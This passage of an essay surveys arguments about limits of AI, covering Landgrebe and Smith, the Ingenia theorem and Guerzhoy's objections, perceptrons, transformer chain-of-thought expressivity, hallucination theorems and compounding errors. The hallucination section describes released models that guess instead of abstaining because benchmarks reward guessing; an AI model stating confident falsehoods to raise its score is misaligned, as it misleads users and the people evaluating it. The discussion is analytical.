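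This is evidence that a brain needs its parts, but, as with Newcomb's birds, something else might still do the same job. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport also distinguishes emulating a person, or doing a task in the same way, from simulating her, or getting the same results by any method. A pocket calculator gets the results of long multiplication without going through a schoolchild's steps. Landgrebe and Smith grant that AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, plays better than people do, and its developers did not need a model of a Go player's brain.

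They reply that AlphaGo is not intelligent, because it cannot solve new kinds of problems. But AlphaGo still shows that a machine can match people at a task without a model of the human system. Anyone who thinks machines cannot match people at open-ended tasks without such a model needs a further reason.

Rapaport also examines the word "cannot" in premise 3, which may mean either that nobody currently knows how to model a complex system or that no method is possible. Only the second meaning supports the claim that there will never be an AGI. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossibility for purely mathematical reasons, as with the halting problem, but they offer no comparable proof. They argue that the necessary mathematics would be a greater advance than the invention of calculus and that leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, ruled it out.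 Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and remarks that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

The book compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Carnot's premise excluded perpetual motion by any means, but Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2019 only that dialogue does not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". Newcomb used the word "known" in the same way about flying machines. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith write that they do not think the human mind can create the mathematics required. This would be a limit on human intelligence, and they have no theory of human intelligence from which to derive it.

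Rapaport's other main criticism is that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. In their book, they ask that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability that only mathematical proof can provide, although people drive without it. Landgrebe and Smith deny that perfection plays any part in their argument. They say that nobody understands how even a parrot handles a new situation on the first attempt, so nobody has any idea how to imitate it, even roughly.

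This reply is better than the demand for proof, but it assumes that people can build only what they understand. Parrots evolved without anyone understanding intelligence. Animals varied, those that coped better left more offspring, and the offspring inherited the traits that had helped. Farmers bred sheepdogs in much the same way before anyone knew about genes. Both cases show that a process can produce an intelligent thing without anyone having a model of how it works, though they don't prove that a computer program can be intelligent, because both involved living animals.

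Training produces programs in a similar way. Engineers choose a network's design, its training examples and the penalty for mistakes, but not the values of its billions of parameters, and they often cannot explain how the trained network works. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledged in 2019 that deep neural networks can develop models that no human explicitly designed. They maintain that such a network is still a mathematical model and so can capture only the regular patterns in its training data.

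The word "model" changes meaning between the premises. In premise 1 it covers any algorithm, including one that plays Go, while in premises 3 and 4 it means a description of a complex system, such as a person. Computers run only models in the first sense, but it does not follow that engineers need a model in the second sense before a computer can do what a person does.

The word "adequate" causes a similar problem. As Simon reports, the book calls a model adequate if engineers can use it to build something that meets a stated set of requirements. If the requirement is to predict what a particular brain will do, premise 3 is plausible, but nobody needs to meet that requirement to build an AGI. If the requirement is to perform as well as people do, premise 3 amounts to the claim that no such machine is possible, which the argument was supposed to prove.

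### People also learn from the past

The remaining objection is that no program trained on the past can be relied on when the world changes. Landgrebe and Smith ask whether a learning system could stay reliable through continual change, and write that they "remain confident" that it could not. But people also learn from the past, with no guarantee that the future will resemble it. If the lack of a guarantee ruled out general intelligence, people would not be generally intelligent either.

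Landgrebe and Smith think people differ from machines because a human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". But adults have had decades of preparation, and they inherited brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Someone who has never driven can't cope with a skid on an icy road. A person who handles an unfamiliar emergency well usually draws on experience of other emergencies. The dispute is over whether a machine could do the same with its training.

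Simon asks in what sense people cope with complex systems. Nobody knows whether it will rain on a given street at three o'clock a month from now, so travellers pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the stock market, and voters unwittingly elect con men. People do not act as well as somebody with an accurate model of all these systems would. They cope only in the sense that they muddle through with rules of thumb, which a computer can also follow.

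Landgrebe and Smith deny making the argument about coping that Simon attributes to them. They say that people evolved to cope with a changing world, and can do so because they are complex systems and not computers. But being a complex system is not enough, because a hurricane is also one, as Simon points out, and it can't cope with a changing world. Something about the way brains are organised makes them intelligent, and no program may be able to reproduce it. To show this, Landgrebe and Smith would have to explain what the complexity of a brain contributes to intelligence, which would require a theory of intelligence that nobody has.

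## The argument that human-like behaviour cannot be learned from data

Landgrebe and Smith accept that a program with human abilities might exist, and conclude only that nobody can obtain it. Engineers can train a program without understanding it, so this conclusion needs a separate reason why training would fail. The Ingenia theorem would provide that reason. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a proof that creating human-like or human-level AI by learning from human data is intractable.

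Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they grant that human cognition is a form of computation. They therefore accept that a suitable program exists, and even that it runs quickly. They deny only that anyone can find it in a realistic amount of time.

### An engineer with perfect data

The theorem is named after a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia can collect examples of what people do in different situations. The examples contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues make the conditions this favourable to establish a lower bound, meaning that the real task is at least this hard.

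A situation *s* is a string of *n* zeros and ones, and a behaviour *b* is a string of *m* zeros and ones. Computers already store texts, pictures and sounds in this form, and a larger *n* leaves room for more detail. The distribution *D* gives the probability of each pair of situation and behaviour. *B* is the set of all behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the smaller set of those that people might show in situation *s*. Finally, *K* is the greatest length the finished program may have. The problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to use examples drawn from *D* to find a program *A*, no longer than *K*, that with a probability of at least δ(*n*) satisfies

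Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do, in a situation drawn at random. The fraction on the right is the success rate of choosing at random. If people might do two of eight possible things, for example, a random choice is right 25% of the time. The program has to beat this rate by the margin ε(*n*). The other quantity, δ(*n*), allows for bad luck with the examples, since the method only has to produce such a program occasionally.

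Both δ(*n*) and ε(*n*) can be very small, as long as they are non-negligible, which means at least 1/*n*<sup>*d*</sup> for some fixed number *d* once *n* is large enough. With *n* = 1,000 and *d* = 1, Ingenia would succeed with a method that produces, once in a thousand attempts, a program that is right 25.1% of the time instead of 25%.

### The proof

Van Rooij and colleagues connect AI-by-Learning to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here each input is a string of *n* bits and has a label, which is 0 or 1. Someone receives a way to draw labelled inputs at random, a length *k*, and a promise that one of two statements is true:

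1. Some efficient program of length at most *k* always gives the right label.
2. No program of length at most *k* is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2<sup>*n*<sup>1−δ</sup></sup>, where δ is now a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to find out which statement is true. With *n* = 10,000 and δ = 1/2, the excess over one half in the second statement is only 1/2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>−30</sup>.

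Perfection and guesswork are hard to tell apart because the statements are about which programs exist, and the person who has to decide sees only examples. Labels that come from a short program can look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't have the program, and for *k* = 400 there are more than 2<sup>400</sup> programs to try. The intractability of Perfect-vs-Chance follows from a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara on the NP-hardness of learning programs.

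The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some method *M* solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its inputs as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set *K* = *k*. There are two possible behaviours and one of them is right, so the chance level is one half.
3. Run *M* many times, test each program it produces on fresh examples, and keep the best score.
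4. If a perfect short program exists, *M* will almost certainly produce at least one program that does noticeably better than chance. If no short program can do so, *M* cannot produce one either.
5. The best score therefore shows which statement is true, so *M* would provide a polynomial-time solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. Since that problem is intractable, *M* does not exist.

Suppose that *M* succeeds in one run out of a hundred and then produces a program that is right 51% of the time. The chance that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%. In a test on a million fresh examples, luck typically changes a score by about 0.05 percentage points, so 51% is easy to distinguish from 50%.

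Like other results about NP-hardness, the theorem depends on an unproved conjecture. The procedure in step 3 draws random examples and has a small chance of error, so assuming P ≠ NP is not enough. The proof must also assume that randomised procedures of this kind cannot solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe as well.

The obstacle is computing time, not a shortage of data. There are fewer than 2<sup>*K*+1</sup> programs of length at most *K*, and a program that is wrong in at least 1% of situations has at most a 0.99<sup>*N*</sup> chance of getting *N* random examples right. For *K* = 1,000, about 70,000 examples make it 99% likely that every program that fits them all is right more than 99% of the time. If a perfect program of that length exists, Ingenia could in principle try every program and keep one that fits the examples. But there are about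 2<sup>1001</sup> programs to try, and the theorem implies that no shortcut is fast for every distribution.

### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that learning may work for trivially simple situations, but that scaling it to the complexity of human life would take an astronomical amount of time and data. In a ScienceBlog report, Van Rooij gives the example of conversation, where a remark from fifteen minutes or half a lifetime ago may be crucial to what someone should say next. Guest adds in the same report that "we'd run out of natural resources long before we'd even get close".

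The number of possible situations grows very fast, which is why Block's table of conversations would be too large to build. But a large number of situations does not by itself make a task hard to learn. A short program can add any pair of thousand-digit numbers, although almost none of those sums has come up before. Van Rooij and colleagues' argument works only if the theorem rules out a similar shortcut for human behaviour.

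They call present AI systems "decoys", meaning that the systems look human-like but do not approximate human behaviour and are wrong in exponentially many situations. If a system seems very human-like, they write, "you are not testing it critically enough". They extend the conclusion to separate abilities such as language and reasoning, because each has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, since anyone who could quickly make and join the pieces could quickly make the whole, which their argument excludes.

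This is hard to reconcile with the low standard they set. A reply of 50 characters, using only letters and spaces, is one of more than 10<sup>71</sup> possible strings, almost all of them gibberish. A chatbot that gave a sensible reply once in a thousand attempts would do far better than chance, and current chatbots do much better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that strict tests show differences between these systems and people, but those tests don't show that the systems perform at chance level. The theorem is about what happens as *n* grows, so success at one size doesn't contradict it, and the theorem alone cannot show that today's systems have failed.

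It also doesn't establish how soon the difficulty becomes prohibitive. In 2024 van Rooij and colleagues wrote mainly about systems built in the next few decades or so. Their main target was the claim that AGI is inevitable, which they thought nobody could justify without a tractable procedure for producing it. In 2026 van Rooij and Guest wrote about the subject again in an article for psychologists. *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's press release about the article, quotes van Rooij as saying that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". "Never" is a stronger claim than the one made in 2024, and the release gives no new proof for it.

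Guest makes the separate point in the release that predicting what people do is not the same as explaining it. Sailors used tables to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them. This distinction is a good reason not to mistake a language model for a theory of the mind, but the tide example also shows that people can sometimes get good results by learning from past data without a theory.

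### Human behaviour or any behaviour

Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof does not establish what its abstract claims. His main objection is that *D* has two meanings. In the description of AI-by-Learning, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof, *M* has to work on whatever distribution comes with the case of Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not have anything to do with people. A method might therefore learn human behaviour very well and still fail on the distributions in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case its existence would not lead to a contradiction.

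An appendix to the original article does say that the method must work "regardless of the distribution". The proof can work with that requirement, but AI-by-Learning then becomes the general problem of learning any quickly computable rule from examples, and Guerzhoy says it would be misnamed. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some of these rules cannot be learned.

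Guerzhoy supports the objection with a reductio ad absurdum. Since the proof uses no facts about human behaviour, one could replace "human-like AI" with "image recognition in ImageNet" throughout, and the proof would show just as well that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. Yet neural networks have classified ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, well since 2012. A defender might answer that photographs in a collection have a limited size, while the theorem concerns situations of growing complexity. This reply does not apply to another of Guerzhoy's examples, learning whether the average brightness of an image is above or below the middle of the scale. That task is easy for images of any size, yet the same substitution would show it to be intractable.

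The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that every fast method fails on some distribution, but not that human behaviour is such a distribution. Similarly, the problem facing the engineer with 400 switches is NP-hard in general, but if no condition on her list mentions more than two switches, a program can always quickly find a suitable setting or show that there is none. One would have to examine her list before concluding that it is hopeless.

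Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences about things likely to come up. Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij and colleagues attach importance to the restriction that a program must be able to generate examples from *D* in polynomial time. But this restriction excludes very little. It allows situations and behaviours that no person would produce, and labels that come from a cryptographic hash function, a procedure designed so that nobody can work backwards from its output.

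This also undermines the claim to have found a lower bound. Perfect data make Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but requiring the method to work for every distribution may make it much harder. Nobody can say which effect is larger without knowing more about human behaviour.

Van Rooij and colleagues published their proof in the peer-reviewed journal *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published Guerzhoy's objection to it in 2026. The 2026 press release repeats their conclusion without discussing the objection. Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is learnable, and agrees that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

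### Three obstacles to a repair

Guerzhoy thinks one could in principle try to prove the theorem for human behaviour alone, but sees three obstacles. The first is that the proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like", because nobody can prove a theorem about *D* without saying what *D* is. Showing that human behaviour is almost as varied as an arbitrary distribution would be enough, and Guerzhoy would find that very interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues do not show it.

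A second approach is to look for a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including algorithms that hide their inputs. For example, a spy might encrypt messages with a one-time pad, which shifts every letter by a secret random amount that she never uses again. A learner who sees the messages but not the pad can't predict what she will write next, and neither can another person, so the example doesn't separate people from machines. The task is easy if the learner also sees the pad or the spy's working. A useful example would have to be hard to learn even from complete data, and Guerzhoy is not sure that people execute any such algorithm. The complicated algorithms that people are known to execute probably already exist as computer code, which could go into the training data.

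The remaining obstacle is inductive bias, the preferences that lead a learner to choose one generalisation over another when the data fit both. A learner whose preferences suit human behaviour might succeed where a blind search through all programs would take too long. For example, engineers had their first great success on ImageNet with convolutional networks, whose design makes it easy to recognise a shape wherever it appears in a picture. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find equally good biases for AGI, but knows of no proof that finding them is impossible.

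Children pose a difficulty for any attempt to repair the proof, because they come to behave like other people partly by observing them. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, a child's brain carries out a learning algorithm, so a proof that no algorithm can learn human behaviour would imply that children cannot learn it either. The natural reply, which may well be right, is that children are born with brains that suit the task. But then a suitable inductive bias exists, and the question becomes whether engineers can find one.

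### No free lunch

Some people make a more general argument against machine learning, based on the no-free-lunch theorems. These show that no learner does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose that a lamp has two switches, and a learner has seen what happens in three of the four possible positions. Two rules fit everything she has seen:

| First switch | Second switch | Seen? | Lamp under "at least one" | Lamp under "exactly one" |
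|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | yes | off | off |
| on | off | yes | on | on |
| off | on | yes | on | on |
| on | on | no | on | off |

There are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible rules for four positions, and the three observations have eliminated 14 of them. The other two disagree about the last position. If they are equally likely and the learner predicts "on" with probability *q*, she is right with probability

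*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)/2 = 1/2.

The value of *q* makes no difference, so a genius, a neural network and a coin toss all do equally well on average. The same holds for larger problems. If ten positions remain unseen, 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 rules fit the data, and the lamp is on in any given unseen position under exactly half of those rules. More computing power would not help, because the data do not determine which rule is correct.

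The calculation assumes that all the rules are equally likely. If they were, nothing anyone had seen would be a guide to anything else, and a person who had burned her hand on a stove a thousand times would have no reason to expect it to hurt the next time.

In real houses, electricians usually wire a lamp with two switches so that flipping either one always changes it. If 90% of such lamps follow the "exactly one" rule, a learner who always predicts "off" for the last position is right 90% of the time. In a world where 90% followed the other rule, she would be right only 10% of the time. Her average over the two worlds is still one half, but her actual accuracy depends only on the world she is in.

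The theorem therefore applies to people as much as to machines. Averaged over all possible worlds, people would learn nothing useful either. They learn in this world because it has regularities and their brains are suited to many of them. As Guerzhoy points out, the success of learning from experience is a contingent fact about the universe, so anyone who claims that it must fail at some task needs evidence about this universe. A no-free-lunch theorem does not provide it, because it gives every conceivable universe the same weight.

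The Ingenia theorem is more restrictive than this. It guarantees that a suitable program exists, so Ingenia's examples contain enough information, and the difficulty is finding the program in time. But the theorem also covers a vast range of possible targets, and it does not show where human behaviour falls among them.

### Sceptical arguments about language models

Many less formal arguments also turn out to be about learning. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, divides the case against language models into five claims about human-level language:

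1. No computer can produce it.
2. Computers could produce it, but only with an impossible amount of computation.
3. A fast program could produce it, but a language model cannot learn to do so from a feasible amount of data.
4. Language models cannot represent what is necessary, however long they train.
5. Producing it is not a computational process at all.

Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem is an example of the first claim, or perhaps the fifth, since he thinks the brain may compute, in some sense, something that no Turing machine can. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument is an example of the second. When people learn something new, they have to work out which other beliefs it affects, and Fodor held that a computer could not do this in general without an enormous search. But nobody claims that people always do it perfectly, so in Guerzhoy's view the argument shows at most that human-level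 language may be intractable.

In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" and often compared them to older programs that choose each word based only on the last few. Guerzhoy takes this to be a claim about what the models can represent. If accurate, the comparison would be damaging, because a program that uses only a fixed number of preceding symbols cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length.

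Yann LeCun argues that human-level language requires a model of the world and that language models lack one. Universal approximation suggests that a large enough neural network could represent such a model, so his argument depends on whether training on text will produce it. Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large number of sceptical arguments are also about learnability, including some that seem to be about computability or capacity.

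Claims about what can be learned are risky without a proof. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller observed that the language model GPT-2 could not correctly complete the phrase "Three plus five equals", and argued that this was beyond any model trained only on text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, could do such sums. Guerzhoy suggests that either scaling had not yet reached its limit or text alone is enough to learn something like a model of the world. In either case, Bender and Koller had based a conclusion about all such models partly on the failure of one.

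Guerzhoy also argues against the claim that producing human-level language is intractable. Evolution, a physical process, produced creatures that speak. If producing such creatures is intractable, he argues, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds P = NP easier to believe, although most computer scientists reject it. A simpler explanation is that producing creatures that speak was not one of the hard cases of the problem. But evolution took billions of years and had vast numbers of organisms to work with, so its success does not show that engineers will succeed soon.

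### Proving hardness for a particular target

Carnot's argument covers every engine, so he did not need to describe the inventor's. The Ingenia theorem likewise covers every learning method, so it holds whatever future methods are like. But it shows only that for every fast method there is a distribution on which that method fails. A limit on learning human-like behaviour would have to show that every fast method fails on one particular distribution, that of human behaviour, which nobody can describe. Proving this would require showing that learning human behaviour is at least as hard as a problem already known to be hard, and that requires knowing something definite about human behaviour.

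Such proofs are possible when the target is well defined. In the parity problem, each input is a string of, say, 100 bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden selection of these bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This works badly for parity when the hidden selection is large, because a guess that includes one extra bit is right on exactly half of all inputs. That is no better than chance, so the error gives no indication that the guess is close.

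Even for parities, the limit applies only to gradient-based learning. Another algorithm can treat each example as an equation about which bits belong to the hidden selection, and a little over 100 random examples are usually enough to solve for all of them. A comment on the online post *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* notes that an algorithm can learn parities, though a gradient-based one cannot.

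To prove that machines cannot learn human-like behaviour from data, it would be enough to identify one thing that people do and prove that no machine could learn it from examples in a reasonable time. This would not require a complete theory of intelligence. But people acquire their abilities partly by learning and partly by inheriting brains that evolution has shaped, so the proof would also have to show that engineers cannot give a machine an equally good start.

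## Limits proved or argued for one kind of system

Proving a limit for one design is much easier than proving one for every machine that learns from data. The classic example is the perceptron, a simple learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) that the perceptron can never learn some easy tasks.

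### The perceptron and exclusive-or

The simplest perceptron has two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each of which is 0 or 1. It multiplies *x*<sub>1</sub> by a weight *w*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> by a weight *w*<sub>2</sub>, then adds the results. It outputs 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold.

Exclusive-or is the "exactly one" rule for a lamp with two switches: the output should be 1 if one input is 1 and the other is 0. A perceptron that follows this rule has to satisfy four inequalities:

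1. 0 ≤ θ, because the output is 0 when both inputs are 0.
2. *w*<sub>1</sub> > θ, because the output is 1 when only the first input is 1.
3. *w*<sub>2</sub> > θ, because the output is 1 when only the second input is 1.
4. *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> ≤ θ, because the output is 0 when both inputs are 1.

Adding the second and third inequalities gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> > θ, which contradicts the fourth. No weights satisfy all the inequalities, so better training or more examples cannot help.

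Adding two units between the inputs and the output, in what is called a hidden layer, removes the limit. One unit outputs 1 if *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> is greater than 0.5, which happens when at least one input is 1. The other outputs 1 if the sum is greater than 1.5, which happens when both inputs are 1. The final unit subtracts the second result from the first and outputs 1 if the difference is greater than 0.5. When both inputs are 1, the difference is 1 − 1 = 0, so the final unit correctly outputs 0.

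Minsky and Papert's theorems cover much larger machines than this one. Their perceptrons process a picture through a set of fixed detectors, each connected to some of the picture's points, and only the weights on the detectors' outputs are adjustable. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can compute whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector is connected to all the points. Exclusive-or is the case with two points. They also proved that if each detector is connected to at most some fixed number of points, the machine cannot determine whether the figure in a large enough picture is all in one piece.

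Minsky and Papert did not claim that networks with hidden layers have these limits. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical rule. But in 1969 nobody had a good way to train hidden layers, and Minsky and Papert reported an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", which they thought other researchers should confirm or reject. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that can train hidden layers, and exclusive-or was one of their test problems. The theorems are still true, but Minsky and Papert's unproved judgement about other designs was wrong.

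### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each layer updates all the lists at once, and a token's new list can draw on all the tokens before it. After the last layer, the network produces probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a pass. Engineers fix the number of layers in advance, so a longer text means more work within each layer but not more layers.

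This restricts what a single pass can do. Suppose five cups of different colours stand in a row, and the task is to work out their final order after a list of instructions such as "swap the first and the third" and "move the last to the front". A person would keep track of the cups and apply one instruction after another. A network with a fixed number of layers cannot do this if the list has more instructions than the network has layers. It could instead combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, reducing 128 instructions to one in seven rounds. But 256 instructions need eight rounds, so with this method too, any fixed number of layers will be too few for a long enough list.

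A proof has to exclude every other method as well. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on their earlier result that one pass can solve only problems in the class TC<sup>0</sup>. These are the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, using a number of components that grows only polynomially with that length. Each component can take any number of inputs and compute "and", "or", "not" or "most of these are 1". The cup problem is believed to lie outside TC<sup>0</sup>, but nobody has proved it, so the claim that one pass cannot solve it depends on a conjecture, as the limits from NP-hardness do. Under similar conjectures, one pass cannot always determine whether a map of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another.

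The restriction changes if the transformer can write before it answers. Each token it produces becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a token can record the order of the cups so far. Such intermediate text is known as a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much it adds, depending on the number of intermediate tokens for an input of length *n*:

| Intermediate tokens | Problems that transformers can solve |
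|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| about log *n* | at most those that a computer can solve with a working memory of about log *n* bits |
| proportional to *n* | at least those that a machine with a fixed memory can solve in one reading, including the cups |
| polynomial in *n* | exactly those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows rest on a construction in which the transformer imitates a Turing machine, using one token for each of the machine's steps. The construction needs a slightly idealised transformer in which, for example, each part that looks back at earlier tokens gives equal weight to all the tokens it selects. It also shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them, and Merrill and Sabharwal think a polynomial number of passes through a large model is likely to be impractical. Still, with enough intermediate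 tokens, such a transformer can solve the same problems as an ordinary computer running in polynomial time, so its remaining limits also apply to those computers.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the restriction on one pass to trained models. It predicts that if a model's chain of thought is replaced with text that does not depend on its content, such as filler words, the model cannot do better than the best circuit of fixed depth. This holds however the model was trained, because training can change only what the model writes.

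To test this, He and colleagues used a version of the cup problem with 60 possible arrangements, where a random guess is right one time in 60. Small transformers, most with four layers, learned to write down the running result after each instruction and solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128 instructions. When the researchers erased these running results, accuracy fell to chance. Transformers trained to answer at once did well on short lists but failed on long ones, and adding layers only moved the failure to longer lists.

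He and colleagues also erased the working that publicly available models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters produced on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the working did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing everything. These results are less conclusive than those for the cups, because nobody knows how well a circuit of fixed depth could do on such problems. A model that has learned to rely on its working may do badly without it even when one pass would have been enough.

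### Whether language models must state falsehoods

Language models sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. Most language models give every possible text some probability, so they will occasionally produce a false one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) examines how often this must happen even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know".

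Both results concern base models, which have learned only to predict text. Suppose a model's training data contain many statements of people's birthdays, all correct, and 20% of these statements are about someone whose birthday appears only once. Turing found that the share of items that appear once in a sample is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new. So about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays are not in the data. A model that imitates the source well will make such statements equally often. But it has no information about these dates, so it will get them right only about once in 365 times.

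The exact theorem is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *s* is the share of facts that appear once, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that a question can have, and *N* is the number of training examples. For birthdays, *m* is 364. With 100 million examples, the second and third terms together come to about two percentage points, so if *s* is 20% and δ is zero, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

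The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between how often texts that the model rates as fairly probable appear in its own output and how often they appear in the training data. Training on prediction makes δ small, since otherwise the model could improve its predictions just by raising or lowering the probabilities of all those texts together.

The theorem also assumes that the facts follow no pattern. Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling has regularities, or get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear many times in the training data. Models also make errors when they are badly suited to the question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out letter by letter before it answers, reliably gets the right number.

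A model that always says "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and declines everything else. Both are very badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, so δ is large and the bound allows them to make no errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Further training before release can teach models to abstain.

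Released models still hallucinate, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
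|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini comes out slightly ahead. If each wrong answer cost a point, it would score −51 and the other model −4.

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a model that is right with probability *p* expects *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering. This is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a penalty of three points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

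In a later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple remedy on four leading models from different companies. Each model answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who cares mainly about accuracy has a reason not to use the remedy.

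Abstaining does not give a model any more knowledge. If nobody recorded a birthday, no machine or person can work it out, just as nobody can predict a biased coin's flips correctly more often than the bias allows. The theorem about base models adds only that a model that imitates human text well will make up a date.

Other proofs about hallucination use the word differently. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) treats a model's internal parts as bidders in an auction, each holding some knowledge and competing to shape the answer. Its theorem is that when the parts compete over the same fact, four desirable properties cannot all hold: the parts truthfully report what they know, the combined answer is no more confident than the parts justify, every relevant part contributes, and the answer is the best the available knowledge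 allows.

Karpowicz states that the theorem does not prove that any answer must be false, or that every question must cause trouble. In the version for transformers, the amount of excess confidence changes with how the analyst divides the network into parts, even when the model's output stays the same. So the theorem restricts how an account of the model's inner workings can balance, but it does not prevent the model from giving a true answer or answering "I don't know".

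Karpowicz also describes a 2024 result by Xu and colleagues, who define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and that of a computable function that gives the true answers. They show that no language model can learn every such function. By this definition, an honest "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever the question has an answer, and people often hallucinate too.

### Errors that add up

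A system that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time has a 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. For 1,000 steps, the chance is 0.004%. Yann LeCun used this arithmetic in talks in 2023 to argue that language models are doomed. These models produce one token after another, and if each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. He thought that only a major redesign could fix this.

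The formula assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step is equally likely whatever happened at the others. LeCun himself called this a very strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Suppose instead that a system misunderstands one task in a hundred and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes on the other 99. It still gets 99% of steps right, and it completes 99% of the tasks.

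The formula also assumes that mistakes can't be corrected. If a system notices and corrects nine mistakes out of ten, the rate of uncorrected mistakes falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the system completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Sometimes checking the final result is enough, as when a programmer runs a set of tests. A system that succeeds in 37% of its attempts and can recognise success will fail ten times in a row only about 1% of the time.

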